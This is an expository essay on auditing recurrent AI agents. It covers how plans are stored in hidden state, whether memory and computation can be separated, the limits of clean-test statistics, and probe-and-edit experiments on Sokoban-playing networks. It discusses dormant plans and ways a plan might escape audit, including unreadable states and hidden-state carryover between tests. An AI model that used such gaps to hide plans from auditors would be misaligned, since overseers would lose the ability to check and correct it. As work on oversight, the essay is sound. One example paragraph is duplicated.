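# Auditing plans and goals in recurrent agents whose memory and computation cannot be separated

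## Recurrent agents, hidden state and what an auditor looks for

A recurrent agent is an artificial system that chooses each action based on its current observation and a hidden state, which is a vector of numbers carried over from earlier steps. Robot controllers, game-playing programs and some language models work this way because a single observation often leaves out information the task requires. Training, not an engineer, determines what the numbers in the hidden state represent. They may record past events, hold partly finished reasoning about what to do next, or do both at once.

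An auditor is anyone, inside or outside the company that built the agent, who has to judge what the agent will do. A recurrent agent may carry a plan forward in its hidden state, so the auditor may want to find the plan, remove it, or establish that none exists. How well the auditor can do this depends on how the hidden state works, which parts of the system the auditor is allowed to inspect or change, and how much finding no plan would prove.

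### From observation to action

A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it has observed into action. Write oₜ for the observation at step t and aₜ for the action. A memoryless policy uses only the present:

aₜ = g(oₜ)

Here g is a function, in practice a neural network whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed once training ends. The same observation always gets the same response, or the same odds over responses if g picks at random. A memoryless policy can fail under partial observability, where the observation omits part of the situation that matters. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, used a standard example, the T-maze. At the start, the agent sees a cue that shows whether the treasure lies up or down. It then walks along a corridor of 50 or 100 cells and has to turn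 at the end, where it can no longer see the cue, so a memoryless policy can only guess which way to go.

A recurrent policy adds the hidden state hₜ:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), aₜ = g(hₜ)

The function f combines the old state with the new observation, and g reads an action off the result. (Designers often include the previous action and reward in oₜ.) In the T-maze, h only has to keep one bit, up or down, along the whole corridor. Since hₜ₋₁ came from hₜ₋₂ and oₜ₋₁, and so on back to a starting value that is usually all zeros, an action can depend on every observation so far, but only through h. Two histories that end in the same hidden state therefore lead to the same behaviour from then on. Two different hidden states may produce the same action now but different actions later. This makes a dormant plan possible, meaning a difference in the state that will affect only later behaviour.

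Two common choices for f are the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which are both gated cells. At each step, the cell computes gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that set how much of each number in the old state the cell keeps and how much new content it adds. The gates depend on the previous state as well as the input, so what the cell keeps can depend on what it already holds.

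As of 2026, robot control clearly illustrates why recurrent state is useful, because sensors are noisy and often miss quantities such as velocity. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, trained recurrent policies for two simulated humanoid robots. They also trained a non-recurrent network that received the last eight observations at once. It scored well below the recurrent policies on one of the robots, the Unitree H1. One of their recurrent cells is a state-space model, a newer type in which the update is linear in the old state: hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Boₜ, where A and B may vary with the current input. This form lets a computer process long sequences in parallel. Leeftink and colleagues note that such recurrences increasingly serve as the backbone of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements.

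Hybrid language models combine state-space layers with attention layers, which can access earlier text directly, so the fixed-size state is only one of the places where these models store information about earlier text. Looped reasoning models pass an internal vector through the same layers several times before producing an output, with no new observation between passes. Some designs keep this vector for the next output, while others discard it, in which case it cannot itself carry information forward.

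### What training leaves in the state

In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the weights of f and g to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The algorithm works backwards through time, so if a correct turn at step 50 depended on a number that the cell set at step 1, it also adjusts the weights that set that number. This procedure does not specify what any number should represent.

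Lambrechts and colleagues measured how much information the hidden state holds about the belief, which is the probability of each possible situation given everything observed so far and is known to be enough for acting optimally. This information increased during training. In the 50-cell maze, the best networks reached about 6.5 bits out of a possible 6.67, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum return. The researchers then added variables that drifted at random and had no bearing on the task. Information about these variables declined during training, even long after the policy was optimal, but it did not vanish. With four irrelevant variables, the state still held more information about them than about the maze. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a well-trained state contains only what the task needs.

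It is less clear how much information about the future the hidden state gains from training on reward. Leeftink and colleagues argue that the hidden state can encode the value gradient, which is how the total future cost would change if the present situation changed slightly. They tested this on a control problem with known optimal solutions. With training on reward alone, the hidden states of most cell types held no more information about the value gradient than a linear formula applied to the true situation. Adding a training term that directly rewarded encoding the value gradient raised nearly all cell types above that level.

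Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, found something similar in a GRU agent that searched for food and water in a large simulated arena. They could use its hidden state to decode its position 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. But they had also trained this agent to report its own position, and without that extra objective the decoding fell to chance. They used a linear decoder, so the information may still have been present. Even so, future-directed content that is easy to read in one agent may be unreadable in another that differs only in its training objective.

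### Memory, computation, plan and goal

A courier's work can illustrate the terms that an audit needs. Memory is information about past inputs kept because it may be needed later, such as the courier's knowledge that a bridge closed this morning. Computation transforms available information to reach a decision. It may take several steps, as when the courier starts comparing the lengths of two routes at one red light and finishes at the next.

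A plan is a represented sequence of intended future actions that influences what the agent does. A courier's plan might be to stop at the pharmacy, then the school, then the petrol station. A route sheet that the courier ignores is not a plan, because it has no influence on the driving. Nor is a habit of turning left that happens to lead past the pharmacy, because it involves no represented sequence of future actions. A goal is the outcome or quantity that the agent's plans are selected to promote, such as every parcel arriving by five. Another courier might drive the same route to finish near home, so an auditor cannot infer the goal from the plan alone.

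The courier's memory of the closed bridge is easy to tell apart from the half-finished route calculation. Memory and computation may not be easy to tell apart in a hidden state, because the same numbers can serve as both. A state is separable if it divides into a part that only records history and a part that only holds ongoing inference.

### Episodes are the overseer's unit

An episode is a stretch of interaction that the overseer treats as one unit. For the courier, it might be a shift. The depot starts a new page each morning, but the courier still remembers yesterday. Designers also choose whether to wipe an agent's hidden state at the end of an episode, and some deliberately keep it.

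In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) grouped several episodes in the same environment into a "trial" and cleared the agent's hidden state only between trials. In one task, the agent had to find a target in a maze that stayed the same throughout a trial, with a small penalty per step. The best strategy is to explore the maze in the first episode and walk straight to the target afterwards. Training counted reward over the whole trial, and *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximising reward over several episodes implicitly favours fast exploration at the start. Behaviour in one episode then serves reward in a later one, so an overseer who scored each episode separately would see a slow, wandering first run and nothing in that episode to justify it.

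Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, studied what an agent's state carries from one episode to the next. They compared an agent that kept its state between episodes with one that lost its state each time but was told, from the second episode on, which task it faced. In a game with two levers, only one of which gives a reward, both agents averaged 9.5 rewards in ten pulls, which is what a blind first guess followed by nine correct choices would give. The two agents also matched in a corridor with a goal at one end or the other. Alver and Precup conclude that the state carries a belief about the current task. Such a belief is enough to explain the behaviour, but the experiments cannot rule out that the state held other information as well. They are also a limited test of this, because an environment with only two possible tasks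 gives an agent little else to carry.

The hidden state is also only one carrier, meaning something that can bring information from one step or episode to a later one. Other carriers include the weights, if training continues, an external memory such as a file of notes, and the environment, when the agent leaves something there and finds it again. Wiping the hidden state does not change any of these.

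### What the auditor can reach

At the lowest level of access, an auditor can only choose the agent's observations and record its actions. With more access, the auditor can also read the state hₜ at each step. With still more, the auditor can replace hₜ with another vector to see what changes, or use a state reset to set it to a fixed value. Finally, someone may be able to choose the architecture, and so decide in advance how large the state is and what can persist in it.

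The usual categories of auditor access only partly fit recurrent agents. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access (queries and outputs), white-box access (weights and internal activity) and "outside-the-box" access (code, documentation and training data). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) adds a grey-box level, at which evaluators may observe internal activity but not change it. This distinction is useful for recurrent agents because reading the internal activity shows that some information is present, but only changing it can show whether the agent uses that information. Access to code also matters more than usual, because the deployment code determines when the hidden state is cleared, which may never be apparent from the agent's behaviour.

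Neither scheme includes choosing the architecture. An auditor normally receives a finished system, so that choice is made by the developer, or by a customer or regulator who sets conditions beforehand. Outside auditors often have far less access than this. Charnock and colleagues report that companies often limit them to black-box access for days rather than weeks, and that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

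### What a clean result is worth

Assurance is the strength of the conclusion that an audit supports, together with the assumptions it needs. The weakest grade of assurance is that the auditor looked and found nothing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give a sample conclusion for a three-week audit: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." They place it on the lowest of four assurance levels and say the audit would miss, among other things, abilities that take skill to draw out and any deliberate concealment by the company. Their levels rank audits by access, duration and reliance on the company's word. More access, more time and less reliance on the company's word make a search more thorough, but the strength of the evidence from finding nothing still depends on how likely the search was to find a problem if one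 existed.

Clean tests can put a statistical bound on how often an agent misbehaves. If it misbehaves with probability p in each independent test, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this chance drops below 5% at 299 tests. Kaur (2026) gives the same figure for a benchmark of harmful prompts in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Rarer behaviour takes far more clean tests to exclude, about 300,000 for a rate of one in 100,000. Kaur also calculates that 520 clean prompts barely help to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites work from 1993 on how many trials it takes to demonstrate a very small probability of failure.

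Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, bound a different quantity, the probability that the next run shows a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. The guarantee still holds if testers check the bound after every run and stop once it is low enough. In the basic version, the test inputs must be independent draws from the distribution the agent will meet in use. Recurrent agents may not satisfy that assumption, because if the hidden state carries over from one test to the next, 299 tests may be one long test.

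Auditors with access to the hidden state can sample it directly. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) hold the current observation fixed and estimate what fraction of the space of possible hidden states would lead to a forbidden action. The estimate has a chosen margin of error and confidence level. They prove that computing the fraction exactly is #P-hard, so it is impractical for all but small networks. A classifier trained on states that the policy reached during training determines which hidden states count as possible, so the estimate can miss states that arise only after an unusual history. A hidden plan might well depend on such a history.

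The strongest grade is a guarantee that holds under stated assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes such a guarantee as combining a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification within the model. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies this approach to a recurrent controller connected to the machine it steers. It computes the exact set of situations that the pair can reach after a given number of steps from any starting point in a chosen region. If that set contains no unsafe situation, none can occur at that step.

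Zhang and Xu's proof holds for their model of the machine, a recurrent network that approximates the real one, and assumes that every hidden state starts at zero. They say the method extends easily to other starting values, but someone has to specify them. A proof that starts from zero doesn't cover an agent that begins its second episode with the hidden state left over from the first.

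## What it means for memory and computation to be inseparable

A hidden state left over from an earlier episode is a single vector, which an auditor would like to separate into facts the agent gathered and reasoning still under way when the episode ended. Calling these inseparable may mean that the vector has no such parts, that the task forces the agent to estimate and decide together, or that removing either part damages the other. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of an agent while the others are false.

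### Three meanings

The most literal meaning concerns coordinates. The same vector has many descriptions, just as a navigator can give a position as north and east or as distance and bearing. A state is separable if some reversible change of coordinates turns h into a pair (m, w), a record m and scratch work w, which update like this:

mₜ = F(mₜ₋₁, oₜ), wₜ = G(wₜ₋₁, mₜ, oₜ)

The record m takes in each observation without using the scratch work w. The scratch work may draw on the record but holds no fact about the past that the record lacks, so if it is deleted, the agent loses time but no information. When the agent gets extra steps to think but no new observation, w may change but m must not. Without this last condition, the whole state could be called the record and w left empty. A state has *coordinate inseparability* when no pair (m, w) meets these conditions.

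*Stage inseparability* is a property of a task and any limits on the agent's memory, so an engineer can study it before anyone has built a network. It holds when no agent can achieve the best possible performance by first estimating the situation without regard to its goals and then choosing an action from that estimate.

*Removal inseparability* holds when every edit available to the auditor that removes one function also damages the other. If separating coordinates exist and the auditor knows them, the auditor can overwrite w with a neutral value and keep m. Even without such coordinates, the auditor may still find a replacement state with the same memories and none of the unwanted reasoning, perhaps by transplanting a state from another run in which the agent learned the same facts.

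People easily confuse inseparability with two other conditions. One is that many features share the same units. Suppose a state has two units, and training has set them to

unit 1 = m + w, unit 2 = m − w

Suppose a state has two units, one equal to m + w and the other to m − w. Each unit carries both quantities, so switching off either unit damages both. But the state is still fully separable, because half the sum of the units is m and half their difference is w. So finding that single units respond to several unrelated things doesn't show that a state is inseparable.

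Unreadability is a different condition from inseparability. If someone scrambles a neatly divided state with a secret reversible code, an auditor without the code can read nothing, but the coordinates that divide the state still exist, and the agent's builder may know them. There are also states that anyone can read but nobody can divide.

### A running total, a search and a commitment

A courier who adds up fuel receipts carries a running total, say 40. This number records past spending and is also a partial calculation of the month's bill. By the definition above, it is entirely record rather than a mixed state, because only new receipts can change it, not more time to think. If a partial sum is instead counted as ongoing inference, the number is both record and computation, and no change of coordinates can separate the two. Under either reading, an auditor can easily interpret the number.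 The task also doesn't require the courier to estimate and decide together, since the courier can total the receipts before deciding whether to avoid the expensive petrol station.

An unfinished search contains intermediate results that a model can reuse. *HRM-Agent* (2025) trained a recurrent reasoning model to find its way through mazes, some of which changed as it moved. When the model started each step from the internal state it had reached at the previous one, it began closer to the state it would settle into and settled sooner, so it was reusing earlier computation. This result does not show whether the map of the maze and the search occupied different parts of the state.

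A recurrent agent's state may or may not divide into memory and computation. If a maze agent stores the walls it has seen separately from the routes it has yet to try, the state divides this way, and erasing the routes only makes the agent restart its search. Suppose instead that the agent keeps one mark per cell, meaning "blocked", which it sets both when it sees a wall and when its search concludes that a cell leads nowhere. No change of coordinates can recover the walls from these marks, because seen walls and inferred dead ends are marked identically. An auditor can still easily read which cells the agent will avoid.

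If the auditor has only the marks, undoing this second agent's search also erases its map. With a log of what the agent saw, the auditor can clear every mark and then restore only those that stand for real walls.

A commitment the agent has already made is harder to classify. The T-maze agent carries one bit, which records that the cue pointed up and also determines that the agent will turn upward at the end. Extra thinking time does not change the bit, so by the definition it belongs to the record. Separating memory from ongoing computation would therefore not separate facts from plans, and an auditor who erased all of the scratch work would leave the plan in place. With the weights fixed, no value of the bit lets the agent remember "up" without also deciding the turn.

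### Estimating first and choosing afterwards

Control engineers have studied stage inseparability since the 1960s, mostly by working out when it is absent. Leeftink and colleagues credit Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, with the result that the belief is enough for acting optimally. After an action a and a new observation o′, the agent updates the probability b(s) of each situation s by Bayes' rule:

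b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here T is the probability that the action leads from s to s′, and O is the probability of observing o′ there. The formula contains no rewards, so two couriers with opposite aims end up with the same belief if they start with the same belief, drive the same streets and see the same signs.

This is the basis of the separation principle. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes the resulting controller as an estimation policy that turns everything observed into a belief, followed by an actuation policy that turns the belief into an action. Whether the principle applies depends mainly on the information pattern, which is the data the controller has at each decision.

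In this general form, the choosing stage still has to account for how actions affect later knowledge. For example, a courier who is unsure about a bridge may make a detour to look at it. This is unnecessary in the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) case, where the situation x changes linearly, the costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. The best action is then a multiple of the estimate x̂, with the multiplier set in advance. The Kalman filter computes x̂ from the dynamics and the noise levels, without using the costs. The multiplier comes from the Riccati equation, which contains the dynamics and the costs but no noise. The filter and the multiplier can therefore be designed separately.

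The conditions are easy to get wrong. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) notes that some early treatments relied on a proof that assumes Gaussian signals, overlooking that a nonlinear control law makes them non-Gaussian. Small changes to the problem also break this stronger form of separation. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) keeps the linear dynamics and squared costs but lets the control input affect how the sensor responds to the situation. The size of the estimation error then depends on the action, and the LQG recipe is no longer optimal. An agent could still compute a full belief and then choose an action, but it would have to account for how that action affects the quality of its observations.

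### Witsenhausen's counterexample

A more serious failure occurs when a later decision lacks information that an earlier one had. In *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, Witsenhausen (1968) constructed a problem with only two decisions. The first controller observes a random number x₀, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It adds u₁, for a penalty of k²u₁². The second controller observes x₁ = x₀ + u₁ only through noise of variance 1. It then chooses a number u₂, and its only penalty is the squared error (x₁ − u₂)².

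The problem has linear dynamics, a quadratic objective and Gaussian noise. Engineers already knew that a single controller with perfect memory needs only linear rules (plus a constant) in such problems. Here, though, the second controller does not know what the first one saw.

When kσ = 1, the first controller can cancel x₀ completely at an average cost of k²σ² = 1. It can also do nothing and let the second controller output its noisy reading, at the same average cost. As k shrinks and σ grows to keep kσ = 1, no linear design does appreciably better than 1. Witsenhausen instead has the first controller move x₀ to +σ if it is positive and to −σ if it is negative. These two values are so far apart that the second controller almost never confuses them. Nearly all the cost then comes from the first controller's move, and the total approaches 2(1 − √(2/π)), about 0.404.

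Here the first action changes the situation and also conveys information that makes the situation easier to estimate. Witsenhausen described the designer's problem as a compromise between a small first correction and an informative second observation, so the designer cannot work out the estimation and the action separately and then combine them.

Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, determine exactly when linear rules are optimal. For every σ there is a threshold value of k. At or above it, the best pair of rules is linear and essentially unique, and below it, every best first rule is nonlinear. The threshold is zero when σ is at most ½ and rises towards 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5 it is about 1.98, far above the k = 0.2 of the classic test case. Below the threshold, the best first rule also lies outside the "tame" functions, a broad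 class that includes every function that polynomial equations and inequalities can define. A simple rule may still come very close to optimal.

Witsenhausen listed limited controller memory among the causes of such information patterns, which connects them to recurrent agents. An agent at step 10 and the same agent at step 11 are like two controllers, with the hidden state as the channel between them. If the hidden state can't carry enough information, the agent may do better by also storing some in the environment. For example, a robot that can't remember which rooms it has searched can leave their doors open to mark them.

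Tottori and Kobayashi (2022), in *Memory-Limited Partially Observable Stochastic Control and its Mean-Field Control Approach*, solved the LQG problem for a controller with a fixed-size memory, optimising memory updates and actions together. The updates may be noisy and may add to the cost being minimised. In the ordinary LQG problem, the control equation does not depend on estimation. With limited memory, the Riccati equation gains a term that depends on how well the memory predicts the situation, and this term vanishes when the controller can observe everything directly. *Minimum-Information LQG Control* (2016) likewise shows that unlimited memory restores the separation between estimation and control even when sensing is limited, but that in general the backward calculation from future costs is coupled to the forward inference from data.

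An agent short of memory may therefore do best to keep a decision and discard the evidence for it. For example, a courier with room for one note can write "take the ring road" instead of listing six traffic reports. Which information is worth remembering then depends on what the courier is going to do.

A recurrent agent with a finite hidden state does not automatically have stage inseparability, so establishing it requires comparing what the task demands with what the state can hold. The T-maze cue takes one bit, and a Kalman filter whose noise levels have settled needs only one number for each dimension of the situation. An agent with hundreds of units and a small task may have plenty of room for everything that matters about its belief.

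### A value and an estimate in one number

A network may store only the combined result of estimating and choosing, even when the two could run as separate stages. The LQG analysis by Leeftink and colleagues gives such a hidden state, and in one dimension the calculation takes only a few lines.

Let x be the distance of a cart from where it should be, and let the agent set its speed:

dx/dt = u, cost per unit of time = q x² + u²

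The weight q sets how much being out of place adds to the cost. Suppose the total future cost from position x is P x² for some number P. The best u minimises the present cost rate plus the rate at which the future cost changes, which together are q x² + u² + 2P x u. This sum is smallest at u = −P x, where it must equal zero, so q x² − P² x² = 0 and P = √q.

The agent sees x only through noise, so it acts on its estimate: u = −P x̂. Now let the hidden state be

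h = P x̂, so that u = −h

This state is a value weight times an estimate. (Leeftink and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the cost, which changes no action and makes h exactly the slope of the future cost.)

Suppose an auditor finds h = 6. This could come from x̂ = 3 and q = 4, which gives P = 2, or equally from x̂ = 2 and q = 9, which gives P = 3. Both agents choose u = −6, although the first estimates that it is further away and puts less weight on distance than the second.

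If the auditor knows P and it stays fixed, the ambiguity disappears, because the auditor can calculate the estimate from the hidden state as x̂ = h/P. Later motion also distinguishes the two cases. If the estimates are right and the noise is small, h shrinks as 6e^(−Pt). After half a unit of time, the agent with q = 4 is moving at −2.2 and the agent with q = 9 at −1.3.

Reading the weights helps less than one might expect. If the sensor reading is y = x + noise, and L is the gain with which the Kalman filter corrects its estimate, the hidden state changes according to

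dh/dt = P L y − (P + L) h

Swapping P and L leaves this equation unchanged. With P = 2 and L = 3, or with P = 3 and L = 2, the network is dh/dt = 6y − 5h, and the two agents respond identically to any stream of sensor readings. An auditor who knew every weight and the current state still couldn't tell whether h = 6 means an estimate of 3 or of 2. That depends on how the cart's random drift compares with the sensor noise, since L = 3 suits a cart whose drift has nine times the variance of the noise, while L = 2 suits a ratio of four. Later motion distinguishes the two cases because the carts are in different places and therefore produce different readings.

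The auditor therefore needs outside information to divide this state, either the agent's costs or the noise it faces. Leeftink and colleagues make a related point about weights that change over time: estimation and control "are not two separate stages, but enter the same coordinates additively". The arrangement in the example is possible but unusual, since training on reward alone seldom gave their networks noticeably value-weighted states.

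### Any recurrent agent could run on a log

Behaviour alone can never reveal an inseparable state, because for every recurrent agent there is another system that behaves identically and keeps nothing but a log. When the update is deterministic, the proof is substitution. Put the formula for hₜ₋₁ into the formula for hₜ, and continue back to the start:

hₜ = f(f(… f(h₀, o₁) …, oₜ₋₁), oₜ) = F(o₁, …, oₜ)

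Lambrechts and colleagues write the hidden state of their networks in this way, as a fixed function of the complete history. If g(a | h) is the probability of action a in state h, define

q(a | history) = g(a | F(history))

Here q is a rule for choosing actions, not the cost weight above. After every history, a system that stores every observation and applies q at each step gives each action the same probability as the recurrent agent does.

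If the update involves chance, the same history can lead to several hidden states, and the rule averages over them:

q(a | history) = Σₕ Pr(hₜ = h | history) g(a | h)

The history must now include the agent's own past actions, because they carry information about chance events inside the agent. Suppose an agent flips a coin once, stores the result, and then always goes left or always goes right depending on that result. A rule that ignored past actions would give each direction a probability of one half at every step, so a copy following it would switch between left and right at random. A rule that uses the first action gives the same direction a probability of 1 from then on. The probability of a whole run is the product of these action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses, so if every factor matches, the copy produces each run with the same probability as the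 original agent.

Game theorists have long had a version of this result. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) proves one form of it, in which a player who forgets nothing can replace any strategy that picks a complete plan at random at the start with one that randomises move by move. *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* (2022) treats strategies with finite memory. Its replacement strategy tracks the probability of each memory state of the original strategy, given the play so far.

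The log-based system is separable by construction. Its log records only history, and the system repeats all of its reasoning at each step instead of carrying any forward. Inseparability is therefore a property of a system's implementation, not its behaviour. Two systems can pass and fail the same behavioural tests even if only one of them mixes its records with its reasoning.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained two networks that come close to this situation. Both learned to add two long numbers correctly, digit by digit, which requires remembering only the carry. The simple recurrent network had to produce its answer from the hidden state alone. The "dual" network had an extra layer outside the recurrent loop that received both the hidden state and the current digits. In base 10, the simple network used ten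 active recurrent units, only one of which had a plain interpretation, as the carry. The dual network used two, and both dealt with the carry, whatever the number base. The simple network had to do its arithmetic in its recurrent units, and the same pressure exists in any agent whose action depends on the hidden state alone.

The equivalence does not account for computation time. If a recurrent agent has spread a search over a thousand steps, its log-based copy must repeat all thousand steps of the search before its next move. The equivalence also requires fixed weights and a log that reaches back to a known starting state, through earlier episodes if nobody cleared the state between them. The copy keeps any plan the original had, so if a certain input will activate a dormant plan in the original, the copy will do the same thing on the same input. An auditor can read the log, which is the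 appeal of architectures built on explicit logs, but q may be as opaque as the network it replaced.

Anyone with a deterministic agent's weights, starting state and complete input log can recompute every hidden state the agent ever had, even if nobody saved them. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) uses this in training. Before the agent resumes collecting data, the algorithm rebuilds its state from the inputs processed since the last reset. The result matches what continuous running would have produced under the current weights, whereas saved states become outdated as training changes the weights. An auditor reconstructing an incident therefore needs the version of the weights that was running at the time, and also a record of the random draws if the state updates involved chance.

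### The argument that plans can escape audit

The worry about inseparable states can now take the form of an explicit argument:

1. The state that a recurrent agent carries drives its actions.
2. Record and plan cannot be divided within that state.
3. Auditing for plans requires dividing them.
4. Therefore plans can escape audit.

Premise 1 is true almost by definition, since aₜ = g(hₜ). But the state can also contain information that doesn't matter to action, as the experiments of Lambrechts and colleagues showed with irrelevant variables.

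Premise 2 is true of some implementations and false of others. The cell marks and the T-maze bit support it, while the dual network shows that a small change of architecture can move computation out of the state. Results about tasks support the premise only indirectly. Witsenhausen's two controllers have no hidden state, so his theorem cannot show that a hidden state mixes memory and computation. At most, it suggests that training could benefit from mixing the two when memory is limited. The premise also concerns plans, and a settled plan can be stored with the records in memory even if the state divides perfectly into memory and ongoing computation.

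Premise 3 is the contested one, and as a general claim about reading it looks false. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) reports linear probes trained on the hidden state of an LSTM agent that steered a simulated drone around intruding aircraft. From that single state, the probes decoded the drone's position with scores of 0.80 to 0.86, the distance of the nearest intruder with 0.72 and the next action with 0.91. The last score is expected, because the agent picks its action from the same state, but none of the probes required anyone to divide the state first. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also decoded past and future positions without dividing the state. In these cases, however, the auditor knew what to look for, and the cart shows that a reading can also depend on outside facts such as the costs or the noise.

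Premise 3 is much more plausible for removal, because deleting a plan while keeping the agent useful requires an edit that removes the plan and leaves the rest working. A designer can try to make such edits possible in advance. Zou and Donz (2026), in *MMLA*, do this by giving an agent two carriers with separate writers and separate resets, but they have not yet shown that the complete design brings any benefit. An auditor who is willing to lose the memory as well can reset the whole state without any such division.

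Reading a plan and removing it are therefore separate problems. A probe succeeds if the plan is present in any form it can extract, but selective removal must also leave the rest of the agent working. In the T-maze, an auditor can read the agent's coming turn from a single bit, but editing that bit to cancel the turn also erases or falsifies the agent's memory of the cue.

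## Plans in recurrent state: what the Sokoban agents show

The T-maze agent carries a plan for a single turn. In agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers have found plans that reach about 50 moves ahead and have worked out much of how the networks build and revise them in their hidden state. Although the networks use the same hidden-state values to store a plan and to work on it, the plans were easy to read, for reasons that may not hold in other agents.

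### A puzzle with nothing to remember

In Sokoban, a player moves around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. An agent that acts before working out a whole route will often get stuck.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a family of recurrent agents on this game, which they called DRC, for "deep repeated ConvLSTM". A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose state has the shape of the board. It consists of many channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. The layer updates a square from that square and its neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board. The version that later researchers studied most, DRC(3,3), stacks three of these layers and runs the whole stack three times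 before every move. Each run is a tick. If f stands for one run of the stack, then

hₜ = f(f(f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), oₜ), oₜ)

The second and third ticks bring no new observation, so they can only process further what the network already has.

The agent learned from reward alone, without being given the rules of the game, a search procedure or examples of good play. It received some reward for each box on a target, more for finishing the level, and a small penalty per step. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the ordinary test levels. A version with flat LSTM layers, whose state has no board layout, solved 74%.

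Guez and colleagues also gave trained agents extra computation before acting, by forcing them to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. On a set of harder levels, this raised the DRC agents' success rate by about 5%. They found no such gain for a flat LSTM.

The agent sees the entire board at every step, and each move has a fixed result, so the best next move depends only on the present board. The hidden state therefore doesn't need to store any facts, and the record m can be empty. Anything useful in the state must be scratch work w, which is computation the agent has already done, such as part of a route. Losing it should slow the agent down but lose no information. One of Guez and colleagues' agents, with a single layer and a single tick, fits this description. It still solved about 95% of the easy levels when they reset its state at every step.

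### Two conditions for finding a plan

An agent that plays well and improves with extra time may be planning, or it may have learned a large set of good habits. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, therefore set two conditions for what they call a causally represented plan. Let zₜ be the network's current internal state, sₖ a possible situation at some later step k, and m a simple model such as a linear probe (not the record m above).

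The first condition is prediction. From the present state, the simple model must be able to say what the agent would do in the later situation:

aₖ ≈ m(zₜ, sₖ)

In Sokoban, such a reading takes the form "if a box is on this square, the agent will push it left". The second condition is causality. If a researcher edits zₜ so that m outputs a different reading, the agent's later actions must change to match. The courier's route sheet would fail this condition because the courier ignores it.

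### Reading the plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, began by guessing that a planning agent would keep a separate prediction for each square in Sokoban, because what happens to a square depends only on its immediate surroundings. They looked for two concepts: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right or never. The correct value depends on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could only label the squares after the episode ended.

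Their smallest probes take the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square and combine them with 160 learned weights to score the five possible answers. Most squares have the answer "never", so Bush and colleagues measured success with the macro F1 score, which gives all five answers equal weight and has a maximum of 1. Bush's summary, *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, reports scores above 0.8 for the agent's direction and above 0.86 for the box's, at every layer. Probes given the picture of the board instead scored 0.2 and 0.25. This comparison matters because a powerful enough probe could compute a route from the picture by itself. Giving the probes the neighbouring squares' numbers as well barely helped, so the prediction for a square is located at that square's own position in the state.

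Bush and colleagues drew the decoded answers on the board as arrows, which joined into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and they sometimes changed. In one level, the decoded plan initially took a box along a short corridor. The agent would then have had to get below the box to push it up to the target, but the box would have blocked its way. The plan switched to a longer route.

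The researchers also held the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks per episode. Over those ticks, the decoded plan increasingly matched the agent's eventual moves. Memorised solutions would not obviously improve while the board stayed the same.

To test causality, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one. They added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the state at squares on the short route, and the vector for a suitable direction where the long route began:

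g′ = g + w

Here g is the set of 32 numbers at a square, and w is the vector for the chosen answer. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In the third layer, edits concerning the agent's own path succeeded in 98.8% of cases, and those concerning a box's path succeeded in 80.6%. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively. The 27.8% is an average over five sets of random vectors with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so some sets must have diverted the agent often. The difference from random vectors is therefore clearer for box paths, even though those edits succeeded less often.

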